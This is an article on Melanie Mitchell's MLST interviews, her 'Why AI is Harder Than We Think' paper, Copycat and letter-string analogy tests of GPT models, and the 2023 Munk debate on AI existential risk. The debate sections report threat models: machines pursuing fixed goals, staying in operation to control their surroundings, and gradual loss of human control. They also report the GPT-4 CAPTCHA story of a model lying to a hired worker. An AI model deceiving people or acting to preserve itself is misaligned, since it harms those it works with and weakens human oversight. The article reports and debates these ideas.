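# Tim Scarfe's interviews with Melanie Mitchell on abstraction and AI hype

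## The podcast, the guest and the 2021 interview on why AI is harder than people think

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a long-form podcast and YouTube channel on AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Its host, Tim Scarfe, interviewed the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in July 2021 and September 2023 about how far AI systems are from humanlike intelligence. Between the interviews, Mitchell argued in the June 2023 Munk debate that AI is not an existential threat, and Scarfe took her side in a commentary episode.

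Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Forecasts of AGI matter to the debate on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of damage civilization could never recover from, because most accounts of how AI could cause such a disaster begin with a machine at least as capable as people. Large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, have done the most to make forecasters expect AGI sooner. In 2021 the best known was OpenAI's GPT-3. Mitchell's main complaint about AI of that period was that it lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, causes and other people that humans rarely put into words.

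Keith Duggar and Letitia Parcalabescu joined Scarfe as co-hosts for the 2021 interview. Duggar is a regular on the programme, and commenters under the episode credit him with bringing in philosophy and physics. Parcalabescu makes AI Coffee Break, a YouTube channel about AI research. Another commenter praises the show's choice of guests, naming Mitchell, François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Walid Saba, who all doubt that deep learning alone will lead to AGI.

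Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and has also taught computer science at Portland State University. She told Quanta Magazine in *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots* that she was teaching high-school mathematics in New York, and had never taken a computer science class, when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on how something like intelligence can arise from parts that have none. Hofstadter did not answer her letter or her daytime calls, but he picked up when she rang his office at ten at night. She followed him to the University of Michigan, where she wrote Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters, for her doctorate.

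### Episode 57 and its long introduction

Machine Learning Street Talk released episode 57, *Why AI is harder than we think*, on 25 July 2021. Its description is nearly word for word the abstract of the paper Mitchell had posted that spring. The interview starts at 26 minutes 51 seconds, after a seven-minute section headed "Framing", a short segment on the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, Parcalabescu's introduction of the guest, six minutes on a visit Mitchell and Hofstadter made to Google, and about five minutes on the paper.

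Histories of AI's disappointments usually begin with the Dartmouth workshop, because its organisers thought that ten men could get a long way in two months. Mitchell had corrected the popular version of this story a month earlier, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Melanie Mitchell on Why AI is Hard*. She said the organisers did not promise to solve AI in a summer, only to make very large advances on its basic problems. The Google story, which Mitchell tells at the start of her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, is an odder choice for a sceptical programme. Hofstadter told a room of Google researchers he was terrified that machines might match human creativity by shallow means, a fear that makes sense only if AI might succeed.

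Even so, the order of the material favours doubt. Listeners hear about the founders' missed target, and then an account of why experts keep missing theirs, before the interview begins. No chapter title presents the case that AGI may be near.

### A history of missed dates

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) uses past predictions as evidence that experts overestimate how quickly AI will progress. She quotes Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Claude Shannon, who a year later expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Funding rose on such promises (an "AI spring") and collapsed when they failed (an "AI winter"). In the 1980s companies built expert systems, programs made of rules that human specialists had written down. These failed in unfamiliar situations because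 the specialists also relied on common sense they had never thought to write down. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

Shane Legg's forecast has held up better than the others on her list. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether it has depends on how you define human level, but his forecast no longer looks as clearly wrong as Simon's.

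A run of missed dates is stronger evidence against forecasters in general than against any particular date. Rutt made a similar point to Mitchell, citing the saying that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. She said this might be true of AI, but that nobody knows how long the long run is. She also told him that she thinks intelligent machines are quite possible, and that the field lacks a science of intelligence.

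Self-driving cars are the paper's opening example. Newspapers and carmakers had promised them for 2020, but they did not arrive on time. Driverless services have grown since. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year before, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. By then the service operated in 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It still expands one area at a time, and Lambert (2026) described the October additions in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in mid-2026, and its remote staff help a car about four times for every 100 rides.

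In the Quanta interview, Mitchell explained why driving was hard to automate. A driver knows to stop for a cinder block and may drive over a tumbleweed, but there is no limit to what might turn up in a road. Engineers therefore set a threshold for how sure the car must be that it sees an obstacle. With a low threshold the car brakes unnecessarily, but with a high one it may hit somebody. The calls for remote help are consistent with her explanation, though Hubbard doesn't break down what prompted them. Mitchell was right about 2020, but she also expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue, and no winter has followed.

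### Narrow progress and general intelligence

Mitchell traces the overconfidence to four fallacies. One is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that each success at a single task is a step towards AGI. Admirers described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 this way. In reply, Mitchell cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called this the first-step fallacy, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Hubert Dreyfus saw common sense as the obstacle between narrow and general intelligence.

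Her best illustration is in the Quanta interview. DeepMind trained a program to play the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The program played far better than people. But when other researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, a change a person would hardly notice, the program could no longer play. Mitchell thinks it had learned patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle or a ball.

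If she was right about the continuum, later systems should have gone on excelling at one task and failing at closely related ones. The evaluation group METR has produced the most cited measurements of AI progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and looked for the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they called its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours, so a model with a ten-hour horizon need not work for ten hours. The best model of March 2025 had a horizon of about one hour. On METR's original chart the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in *AI R&D-relevant model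 capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Those tasks are largely software, and a sceptic can fairly argue that progress on software isn't progress toward general intelligence. METR therefore added tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works best where a computer can check the answer.

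A deeper difficulty with drawing any such line upwards is that AI, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, has no equivalent of the degree Celsius, a unit that stands for the same amount everywhere on the scale. A benchmark can rank two models without measuring how much better one is, and a small rise in score may go with a large jump in ability or almost none. Mitchell asked in 2021 how anyone could assess progress towards general intelligence, and if Lewis is right, that question is still open.

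Still, her charge of fallacy applies much better to Deep Blue than to the models of 2026. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas a current language model uses the same network to write software, do mathematics and hold a conversation, and it has improved at all three together. The weak results on judgment show a gap in its abilities, but they don't show that its skills are isolated. Of the four fallacies, this is one of the two for which her argument has weakened most.

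### Easy things and hard things

Mitchell also argues that what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, and vice versa, though people usually assume the opposite. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers but lacked a one-year-old's perception and mobility, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, arguing that a billion years of experience have gone into the sensory and motor parts of the brain, while deliberate reasoning is a thin, recent layer on top. People use the older skills without conscious effort, so they don't notice how complicated those skills are.

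DeepMind's researchers had described Go as one of the most challenging domains. Mitchell asks who finds it challenging, and borrows an example from Gary Marcus, the game of charades. Charades requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. A six-year-old can play it, but no machine could in 2021.

Mitchell listed things that people do easily but machines fail at: making sense of a scene, carrying on a conversation, and walking down a crowded sidewalk without bumping into anyone. Conversation no longer belongs on that list. In June 2021 she told Rutt that a conversation like theirs was far beyond any AI, but within two years chatbots were having such conversations with the public.

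The physical half of the paradox has held up better. Rutt brought up a test he credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak: put a robot in a strange kitchen and have it make coffee. The closest trial so far is by the robot maker Figure, whose humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never entered. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, gives the success rate as 56%, against 9% for a version trained without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour. The marking was strict, with a robot failing if it left one toy out of the basket or if a person had to step in for safety, as the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 explained in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. But the robots had already trained on these three chores elsewhere, and only the homes and the objects were new.

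Robots on sale are further behind. The company 1X sells a home humanoid called NEO for about $20,000. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, admired its hands, which have a sense of touch, but thought it needed reliable autonomy before it could do everyday chores. In October the Russian magazine Компьютерра, in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), reported that an operator in a virtual-reality headset still controls it. As Moravec's paradox would lead one to expect, language models complete ever longer programming tasks while robots fail at nearly half of their attempts to tidy a room, fold towels or make a bed. This is the best supported of Mitchell's four points. But the jump from 9% to 56% suggests that large-scale data, which worked for language, may also work for housework.

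### Wishful mnemonics

The phrase "wishful mnemonic" comes from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then treated the name as proof of what the part did. He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it understood. Mitchell finds the habit widespread. An IBM executive said that Watson could read all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and AlphaGo's lead researcher spoke of what the program "thought" during a match.

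She extends the point to tests. Researchers named one set of language tasks the General Language Understanding Evaluation, machines outscored people on it, and journalists wrote headlines saying that computers understood language better than humans. The systems had often used shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the questions that reveal the answer without requiring the skill the test is supposed to measure. Rutt objected that none of this is strictly a fallacy, and Mitchell agreed that the word did not quite fit.

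It has held up as advice on language, and METR's chart is a recent example. "Time horizon" sounds like how long a model can work alone, and according to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review noted how often people misread the plot. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that many people who share the chart conclude that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. A measurement of software tasks isn't enough by itself to support that conclusion.

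One part of Mitchell's argument has weakened. She objected to the word "learning" for machines because people can use what they have learned in new circumstances, and machines often could not. The Breakout program, for example, failed when its paddle was shifted a few pixels. Figure's robots, however, used what they had learned in 30 unfamiliar homes and succeeded more than half the time.

### Intelligence and the body

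The last of the four assumptions is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a powerful enough computer with the right software would have it. Mitchell quotes the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expected that understanding documents at a human level would take networks with trillions of connections and trusted the hardware people to supply them. She counters with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on perception, action and emotion. On this view, even abstract ideas rest on physical ones, as everyday metaphors suggest.

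She then uses the theory to criticize the literature on AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, and imagines a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to its old level by eliminating people. Mitchell replies that such a machine would be superintelligent yet lack basic common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that superintelligence is possible without common sense. Eevee (2021) shared the paper on a forum for effective altruists in a post titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recommending it as a perspective uncommon among people who worry about AI.

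This section of the paper brought Mitchell the most hostile mail. Critics pointed out that Stephen Hawking did first-rate physics while almost completely paralysed. She told Rutt that she found such arguments specious, and Hawking did have a working body for his first two decades. Rutt's own objection is harder to answer. He asked why a machine's intelligence must resemble a human's, even if emotion is indispensable to human intelligence. Mitchell said that machines that share our world, such as self-driving cars, need a deep understanding of people, but conceded that whether this requires something like emotion is open to debate.

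That concession matters because all the research she cites is on humans and other animals. It shows how one kind of intelligence developed, but leaves open whether there are others. Language models, which have no bodies and learn mostly from text, have since made large gains in coding and mathematics. This should not have happened if such abstract work required a body. The argument against Bostrom and Russell also has a problem, since a machine can know what people want and still pursue something else. Their examples only require a machine with the wrong goal, and that machine may have plenty of common sense.

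Mitchell proposed giving machines common sense by building in what babies seem to know about space, time, causes and other living things. She would also have researchers build in the abilities to abstract a general concept from particular cases and to draw analogies from past experience, though she thought no one knew how to program either ability.

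## Analogy-making: the Copycat program and the dispute over language models

Mitchell had already tried to program analogy-making in her doctoral work on Copycat. She and her hosts spent nearly nine minutes of the 2021 interview discussing the program. She built it as a model of human thinking, so it shows what she believes a machine must do to make an analogy. Researchers later used its letter puzzles to test whether language models can make analogies.

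### Why analogy matters

Making an analogy means seeing that two different situations share the same underlying structure. Mitchell thinks abstraction depends on this, because people extend a concept to new cases by analogy. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2021) uses the word "bridge" as an example. People who know about bridges over rivers also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song and bridging the gender gap, and they can use one leg to make a bridge from a couch to a coffee table. A computer vision system in 2021 could label a photo of the Golden Gate as a bridge, but it had none of this wider understanding.

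Most analogies are less noticeable than metaphors. In her Lex Fridman Podcast episode, Mitchell pointed out that people make an analogy whenever they answer a friend's story with "the same thing happened to me". She also described seeing a cyclist with a dog running alongside on a leash. Nobody is walking, but an onlooker recognises a kind of dog-walking and guesses that the cyclist isn't on the way to work. Hofstadter's research group, the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, holds that the brain makes analogies many times per second, because recognising anything as an instance of a familiar kind involves an analogy.

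This definition is very broad. If all recognition is analogy, then a program that labels photos also makes simple analogies, and it differs from a person in how far it can stretch a concept. Psychologists also have other theories of concepts, some based on stored examples and others on mental simulation.

Mitchell's forecast was consistent with her theory. She told Fridman that human-level AI was more than 100 years away, and guessed that it would need something closer to human cognition than larger versions of existing systems. But she added that big data and huge networks had already taken AI further than she had expected, and that she could be wrong.

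### How Copycat solves a puzzle

Hofstadter devised the puzzles. In one, abc changes to abd, and you have to change ijk in the same way. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995) reports that almost everyone answers ijl, because they see that the last letter has changed to the next one in the alphabet. You could also answer ijd, on the rule that the last letter always becomes d, but few people find that satisfying.

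Copycat stores its knowledge in a network of about 60 concepts, including the 26 letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Links between concepts show how easily one can stand in for another. The program works on the puzzle in a separate short-term memory called the workspace. At the start of a run, the workspace holds only the three strings, with each letter's identity and position.

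The program solves the problem by running small pieces of code called codelets. One might check whether b follows a in the alphabet, and another might propose that the c in abc corresponds to the k in ijk. The program picks the next codelet from a pool at random, favoring more urgent ones, and no central controller directs them. When codelets find that b follows a and c follows b, the concept "successor" becomes more active in the network, which triggers codelets that look for successors elsewhere. The workspace comes to represent abc and ijk as two rising sequences. The program then describes the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", applies it to ijk and gets ijl.

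A number called the temperature controls how random these choices are. It starts high, when the program has found little structure and has no good basis for choosing one idea over another. As the program finds structures that fit together, the temperature falls and its choices favor the most promising ideas more strongly. Because some randomness remains throughout, two runs on the same puzzle can produce different answers.

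The string xyz is harder because z has no successor. Many people answer xya, but Mitchell and Hofstadter explain in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* that they ruled this out to force a fresh look at the puzzle. When the program gets stuck like this, a higher temperature lets it break up what it has built and try less obvious ideas. One is that abc sits at the start of the alphabet and xyz at the end, so a corresponds to z. "First" then becomes "last", "right" becomes "left" and "successor" becomes "predecessor". The new rule is to replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor, which gives wyz.

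Hofstadter and Mitchell call these substitutions conceptual slippages. They would make no sense for ijk, where nothing suggests reading the string backwards. Copycat uses the concept "opposite" to distinguish such cases. When that concept is active, the program treats left and right as more alike, so it is more likely to substitute one for the other.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner has a different theory of analogy. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on it, starts with finished descriptions of two situations, written as statements in logic, and looks for the best match between them. Mitchell objects that this leaves out the hardest part, deciding how to describe a situation. The xyz puzzle supports her, because z being the last letter of the alphabet only matters once the obvious rule has failed.

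### Copycat's limits

Mitchell and Hofstadter put all of Copycat's concepts in by hand, and the program could not learn new ones. It was also given both halves of the analogy, whereas a person often has to recall a similar situation from memory. Mitchell wrote in her 2021 review that Copycat's design and settings were also complicated and somewhat ad hoc.

Copycat's domain was deliberately tiny. It left out the sounds and shapes of letters, as well as arithmetic, such as the fact that t comes eleven letters after i. "Successor" was meant to stand for any relationship, such as "parent of" or "neighbor of". In the Computing Community Consortium's *Interview with Melanie Mitchell* (2021), she said that the program's answers matched those of human volunteers "to some extent". But that evidence comes from letter strings, and it can't show that the same mechanism would work for an analogy such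 as "bridge loan". Unlike Copycat, language models pick up their concepts from text and have no built-in procedure for making analogies.

### GPT-3 against the students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter-string puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. The simplest required making the same change to a different string. Harder ones had as many as three complications, which the researchers called generalizations, such as running the second string backwards or doubling each of its letters.

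GPT-3 had no training on the task and was given no solved examples, but it beat the average student. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, mainly because it did better on the simplest puzzles. It also tended to do worse on the same types of puzzle as the students did, with a correlation of 0.7 between its accuracy and theirs. Webb and colleagues concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without anyone designing it.

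They reported failures too. Students were clearly better than GPT-3 at judging which of two stories had the same pattern of cause and effect as a third. In another test, GPT-3 read about a genie moving jewels between bottles and then had to move gumballs between two bowls. It could list the parallels between the story and the task when asked, but its plans for moving the gumballs made no mechanical sense. This failure resembles the lack of common sense that Mitchell complained of in 2021.

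### The shuffled alphabet

GPT-3 may have seen many similar puzzles in its training data, or at least the alphabet in its usual order. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023), using bigger steps between letters and a made-up alphabet. GPT-3's accuracy fell on nearly every type of puzzle, while people's stayed high.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version. They made 28 alphabets in which 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters had changed places, and others from symbols. If b and u trade places, for example, the alphabet begins a u c d e, and "a u c d" changes to "a u c e". Every prompt included the alphabet. They recruited 263 people online, gave each 14 puzzles, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same kinds of puzzle.

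The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over all the alphabets, including the normal one.

| | No complication | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 49 | 33 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 27 | 22 | 20 |

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did worst with symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles. People also struggled with symbols once a puzzle had one complication, and with three complications both people and models did badly with every alphabet. GPT-3's score on puzzles with one complication looks close to the human score partly because GPT-3 was not given the symbol puzzles at that level.

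Lewis and Mitchell also checked that the models could read the new alphabets. GPT-4 always identified the next letter correctly, even when the letters had moved. For moved letters, it identified the preceding letter correctly 97% of the time. So it could find a neighboring letter but often failed to use that information in a puzzle.

A second experiment used grids of digits with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues had invented these puzzles and always left the bottom-right cell blank. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. But replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to either, so unfamiliar material doesn't always make a model less accurate.

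### The argument about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. They argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to work out each letter's position by counting, which language models do badly. On this view, GPT-4 could recognize the analogy but miscounted the letters' positions.

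They tested the idea on a fully shuffled alphabet, with steps of one or two letters. About 100 people took each version of the test. GPT-4 did much worse than people when it could give only an answer. When it could also write and run code, it did about as well as people, with no statistically significant difference. Nobody told it to use code for counting, but it usually converted the letters into position numbers, found the rule and converted the result back. A second shuffled alphabet, made up for the study, gave nearly the same result, so GPT-4 had probably not memorized the answers.

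GPT-4 with code still solved only 70 of 120 puzzles. It missed all 20 that required repairing a sequence with one wrong letter, though in 16 of those it followed another rule that also fitted the example. People make this kind of mistake too.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the improvement might have come from written reasoning rather than code. The researchers told the version without code to give no explanation, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. The best evidence for the counting theory is a set of ten puzzles that required steps of two. GPT-4 used code to measure the step in only one of them, which was also the only one it solved.

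Lewis and Mitchell rejected the theory in their longer paper. They argued that a solver needs to know which letter comes next, but not that b is the sixth letter. They also pointed out that Hofstadter and Mitchell had kept arithmetic out of these puzzles from the beginning. GPT-4's success at naming the next letter supports their argument, at least for steps of one.

Webb and colleagues accept that people don't write code to solve such puzzles. But GPT-4 converted an unfamiliar alphabet into familiar numbers without being told to, and redescribing a problem so that a known method applies is close to what Copycat does with xyz. The code should count as evidence that a machine can solve new analogies, but it is much weaker evidence that the machine thinks as people do, which is the question Copycat was built to explore.

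### What the test can show

Shuffling the alphabet makes a puzzle's material unfamiliar without changing its rule. If a model scores much lower on the shuffled version, its score on the normal alphabet overstated how general its ability was. Lewis and Mitchell showed this for the GPT models they tested, under the conditions they used.

The test doesn't show why a model failed, which might be because it missed the rule or because it found the rule and then lost track of the new order. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, links the failures to three steps, which are retrieving relevant knowledge, abstracting from it and redescribing the problem. A drop in a model's score also doesn't prove that it can't make any analogies, since people's scores fell on some of the altered puzzles too.

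Lewis and Mitchell's volunteers did better than the Los Angeles students on the simplest puzzles with the normal alphabet, so whether GPT-3 beats people depends partly on which people take the test.

All these results are for older models, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out step-by-step prompting and reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The results are therefore poor evidence about the best models of 2026, although *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) relies on the GPT-3 to GPT-4 results in its account of letter strings.

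Reasoning models have done well on other tests of analogy. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), they scored between 83% and 91% on analogy questions, higher than on deduction. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) used puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing a grid of patterns. When the range of possible values grew from 10 to 1,000, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell only from 88% to 86%, on a sample of 100 puzzles. Its accuracy on the arithmetic rules fell further, from 80% to 68%, which fits the view that models can fail at calculation even when they can still find patterns. These puzzles had clean inputs, though, and the study mainly examined uncertain inputs.

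Small models have trouble even with the ordinary alphabet. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a version of Google's Gemma was given two solved examples and then had to replace the first letter of a string with the letter before it in the alphabet. It got that letter right 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. This is weak evidence about the largest models. Lewis and Mitchell have published their data and code, so other researchers can test those models directly on the shuffled alphabets.

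## The 2023 Munk debate and how Scarfe used Mitchell's case

Mitchell thinks machines are a long way from common sense and humanlike abstraction, and therefore from posing an existential threat to humanity. She defended this position twice for the Munk Debates, a Canadian charity, first on its podcast in early 2021 and then on stage in Toronto in June 2023.

### The 2021 debate with Stuart Russell

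The podcast motion was that the pursuit of "true AI" is one of the great existential risks of our time. Stuart Russell, whose climate-control example Mitchell later criticized in her paper, spoke for it, and Mitchell spoke against it. Russell's research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced the episode on 9 February in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), some months before Mitchell's paper and her first MLST interview.

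Russell feared machines that pursue one fixed objective and ignore everything else, like King Midas, who turned his food and family into gold. Mitchell answered that superintelligence was far off, because seven decades of research had shown that AI was much harder than people thought, as the Computing Community Consortium reported.

Much of the debate was about what "intelligent" means. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the episode, sets out Mitchell's argument. Suppose people give a general-purpose AI a simple task, and it uses up all the energy in the universe to carry it out. Anyone would know that nobody wanted this, so the machine lacks common sense that ordinary people have, and calling it superhuman is a mistake. A truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean even when our instructions are incomplete.

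Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as beneficial ones, and that people's values are very hard to write down as a single objective. The commentary concludes that the two meant different things by "intelligence". Russell meant the ability to shape the future in pursuit of many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful. Both could therefore be right, but neither had settled whether someone might build a machine that was intelligent in Russell's sense but not in Mitchell's.

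Her definition can't settle the question either, because a machine that didn't meet the definition could still do the damage. She needs the stronger claim that any machine good enough at planning to be dangerous would also understand people. Even that would not be enough, since a machine can know what people want without wanting it too. One reader of the commentary compared the machine to a person who knows what their parents wanted them to want but keeps their own desires.

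### The motion, the speakers and the vote

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, argued for the motion. Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued against it. The wording did not specify a date or a particular kind of AI.

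The Canadian outlet The Hub published interviews that the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had recorded with each of them beforehand. Tegmark described three routes to disaster: an AI relentlessly pursues a goal that conflicts with ours, a malicious person uses an obedient AI to kill, or companies and governments that hand decisions to AI outcompete those that don't, until people no longer control anything important. LeCun called safety an engineering problem, like making turbojets reliable, and said people wouldn't build a system they couldn't make safe.

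LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about a central question, since he thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future and she did not. Von Wendt (2023), who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, suggested in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that this disagreement helped LeCun and Mitchell, because LeCun looked moderate beside her.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers asked for the final vote by email. The video ended with 61% for the motion, which the organisers later corrected to 64%. Munk Debates' own page, *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), records a three-point swing and a win for Mitchell's side. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* put the gain at four points, and a commenter under von Wendt's post thought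 rounding explained the difference.

The result is weak evidence of who argued better. Nobody outside the organisation knows how many people answered the email, and a swing this small could be due to who replied. Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but many more may have done so, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a net swing. After the debate, nearly two thirds still thought AI was an existential threat.

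### Desires, goals and the hired worker

In her interview with The Hub, Mitchell began by saying that current AI systems are tools with no agency that "don't want anything." People see minds in them because humans are quick to project goals and intentions onto anything that uses language.

Her example was a famous story about GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The New York Times had reported that it hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about being visually impaired. Joseph Cox had told the same story at Vice, quoting a description in which the model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. Mitchell looked into it and found that GPT-4 could not access the web. A person had typed everything in and suggested using TaskRabbit.

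A later investigation, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, supports her. It draws on the files of the Alignment Research Center, the safety organisation that employed the testers and whose evaluation team later became METR. The files show that the testers gave GPT-4 details of a debit card with $250 on it and told it to get a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. Nothing in this setup suggests that GPT-4 decided by itself to look for help.

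Bengio's argument doesn't depend on a machine deciding such things, though. He told The Hub that he did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. He worried that staying in operation and controlling one's surroundings are useful steps toward almost any goal. A person can supply the original goal. Deep Blue protected its king because losing it would have lost the game, even though it did not want anything in the human sense. Mitchell's correction shows that the press exaggerated one model's independence, but it leaves open what a more capable system would do with a goal that someone gave it.

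She also repeated her 2021 argument about common sense, this time as an objection to the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence". According to the automated summary in Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, the other side replied that intelligence is only a tool, that more of it would have made Hitler more dangerous, and that a smarter AI would not automatically care about people.

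### Bad actors and a resilient society

Mitchell thought malicious people were the only plausible route to an existential disaster, and she doubted that AI gives them a power that existing technology lacks. According to Video Highlight's summary of the debate, she said that terrorists can already go online to find information on making weapons, and that a successful attack on all of humanity would still require a series of highly improbable events. Mitchell, who studies complex systems, told The Hub that such systems are fragile but also resilient, because institutions and technologies form layers that protect a society from a sudden shock.

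Her point about information applies better to a chatbot that repeats what is on the web than to a system that can do research. Tegmark argued that AI will become the fastest way to discover any other technology, including a biological weapon, and the more of a scientist's work AI can do, the less it matters what is already online. LeCun answered that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. That helps only if they know how to keep their own AI under control, and Bengio said that problem remained unsolved.

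Resilience against shocks also does not address Tegmark's third route, in which people hand over decisions gradually and each step looks sensible. Griffiths put this scenario to Mitchell, who did not believe it would happen, because humans are a large part of what makes AI work and she saw no sign that AI could soon replace them in every aspect of life. Her reply therefore depended on AI's limits in 2023 rather than on anything about society.

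### Distraction, confidence and proof

Mitchell thought that talk of extinction is itself harmful because it draws attention away from disinformation, bias and lost jobs, and could lead governments to restrict a technology that might benefit science, health care and education. She compared such talk to unfounded fears about vaccines. She also told The Hub that it is "great marketing" to say your product could destroy humanity.

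The complaint has some force because public attention is limited, but it assumes that the motion is false. If AI had a one in ten chance of ending civilization, discussing that risk would hardly be a distraction, and how much attention it deserves relative to nearer harms depends on its estimated probability. Mitchell declined to give a number, according to von Wendt. The other side offered few numbers either. Von Wendt first listed Bengio's estimate of the risk as 10 to 50%, and Bengio corrected him in the comments. The figure came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop and referred to superhuman AI, not extinction.

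Calling the risk negligible for the foreseeable future is a confident claim about decades of research. In 1993 neural networks were a minority interest within AI, and few people could have predicted what the field would look like in 2023. Doubts about language models do not cover the other approaches researchers are trying. Some of these aim to build in the knowledge of objects and causes that Mitchell thinks is missing, and if her own proposals worked, AGI would come sooner.

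A risk can be foreseeable even if it is far off. Governments make climate policy for 2050 and beyond. Bengio said he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because preparation takes time, and the world had spent decades doing little about climate change.

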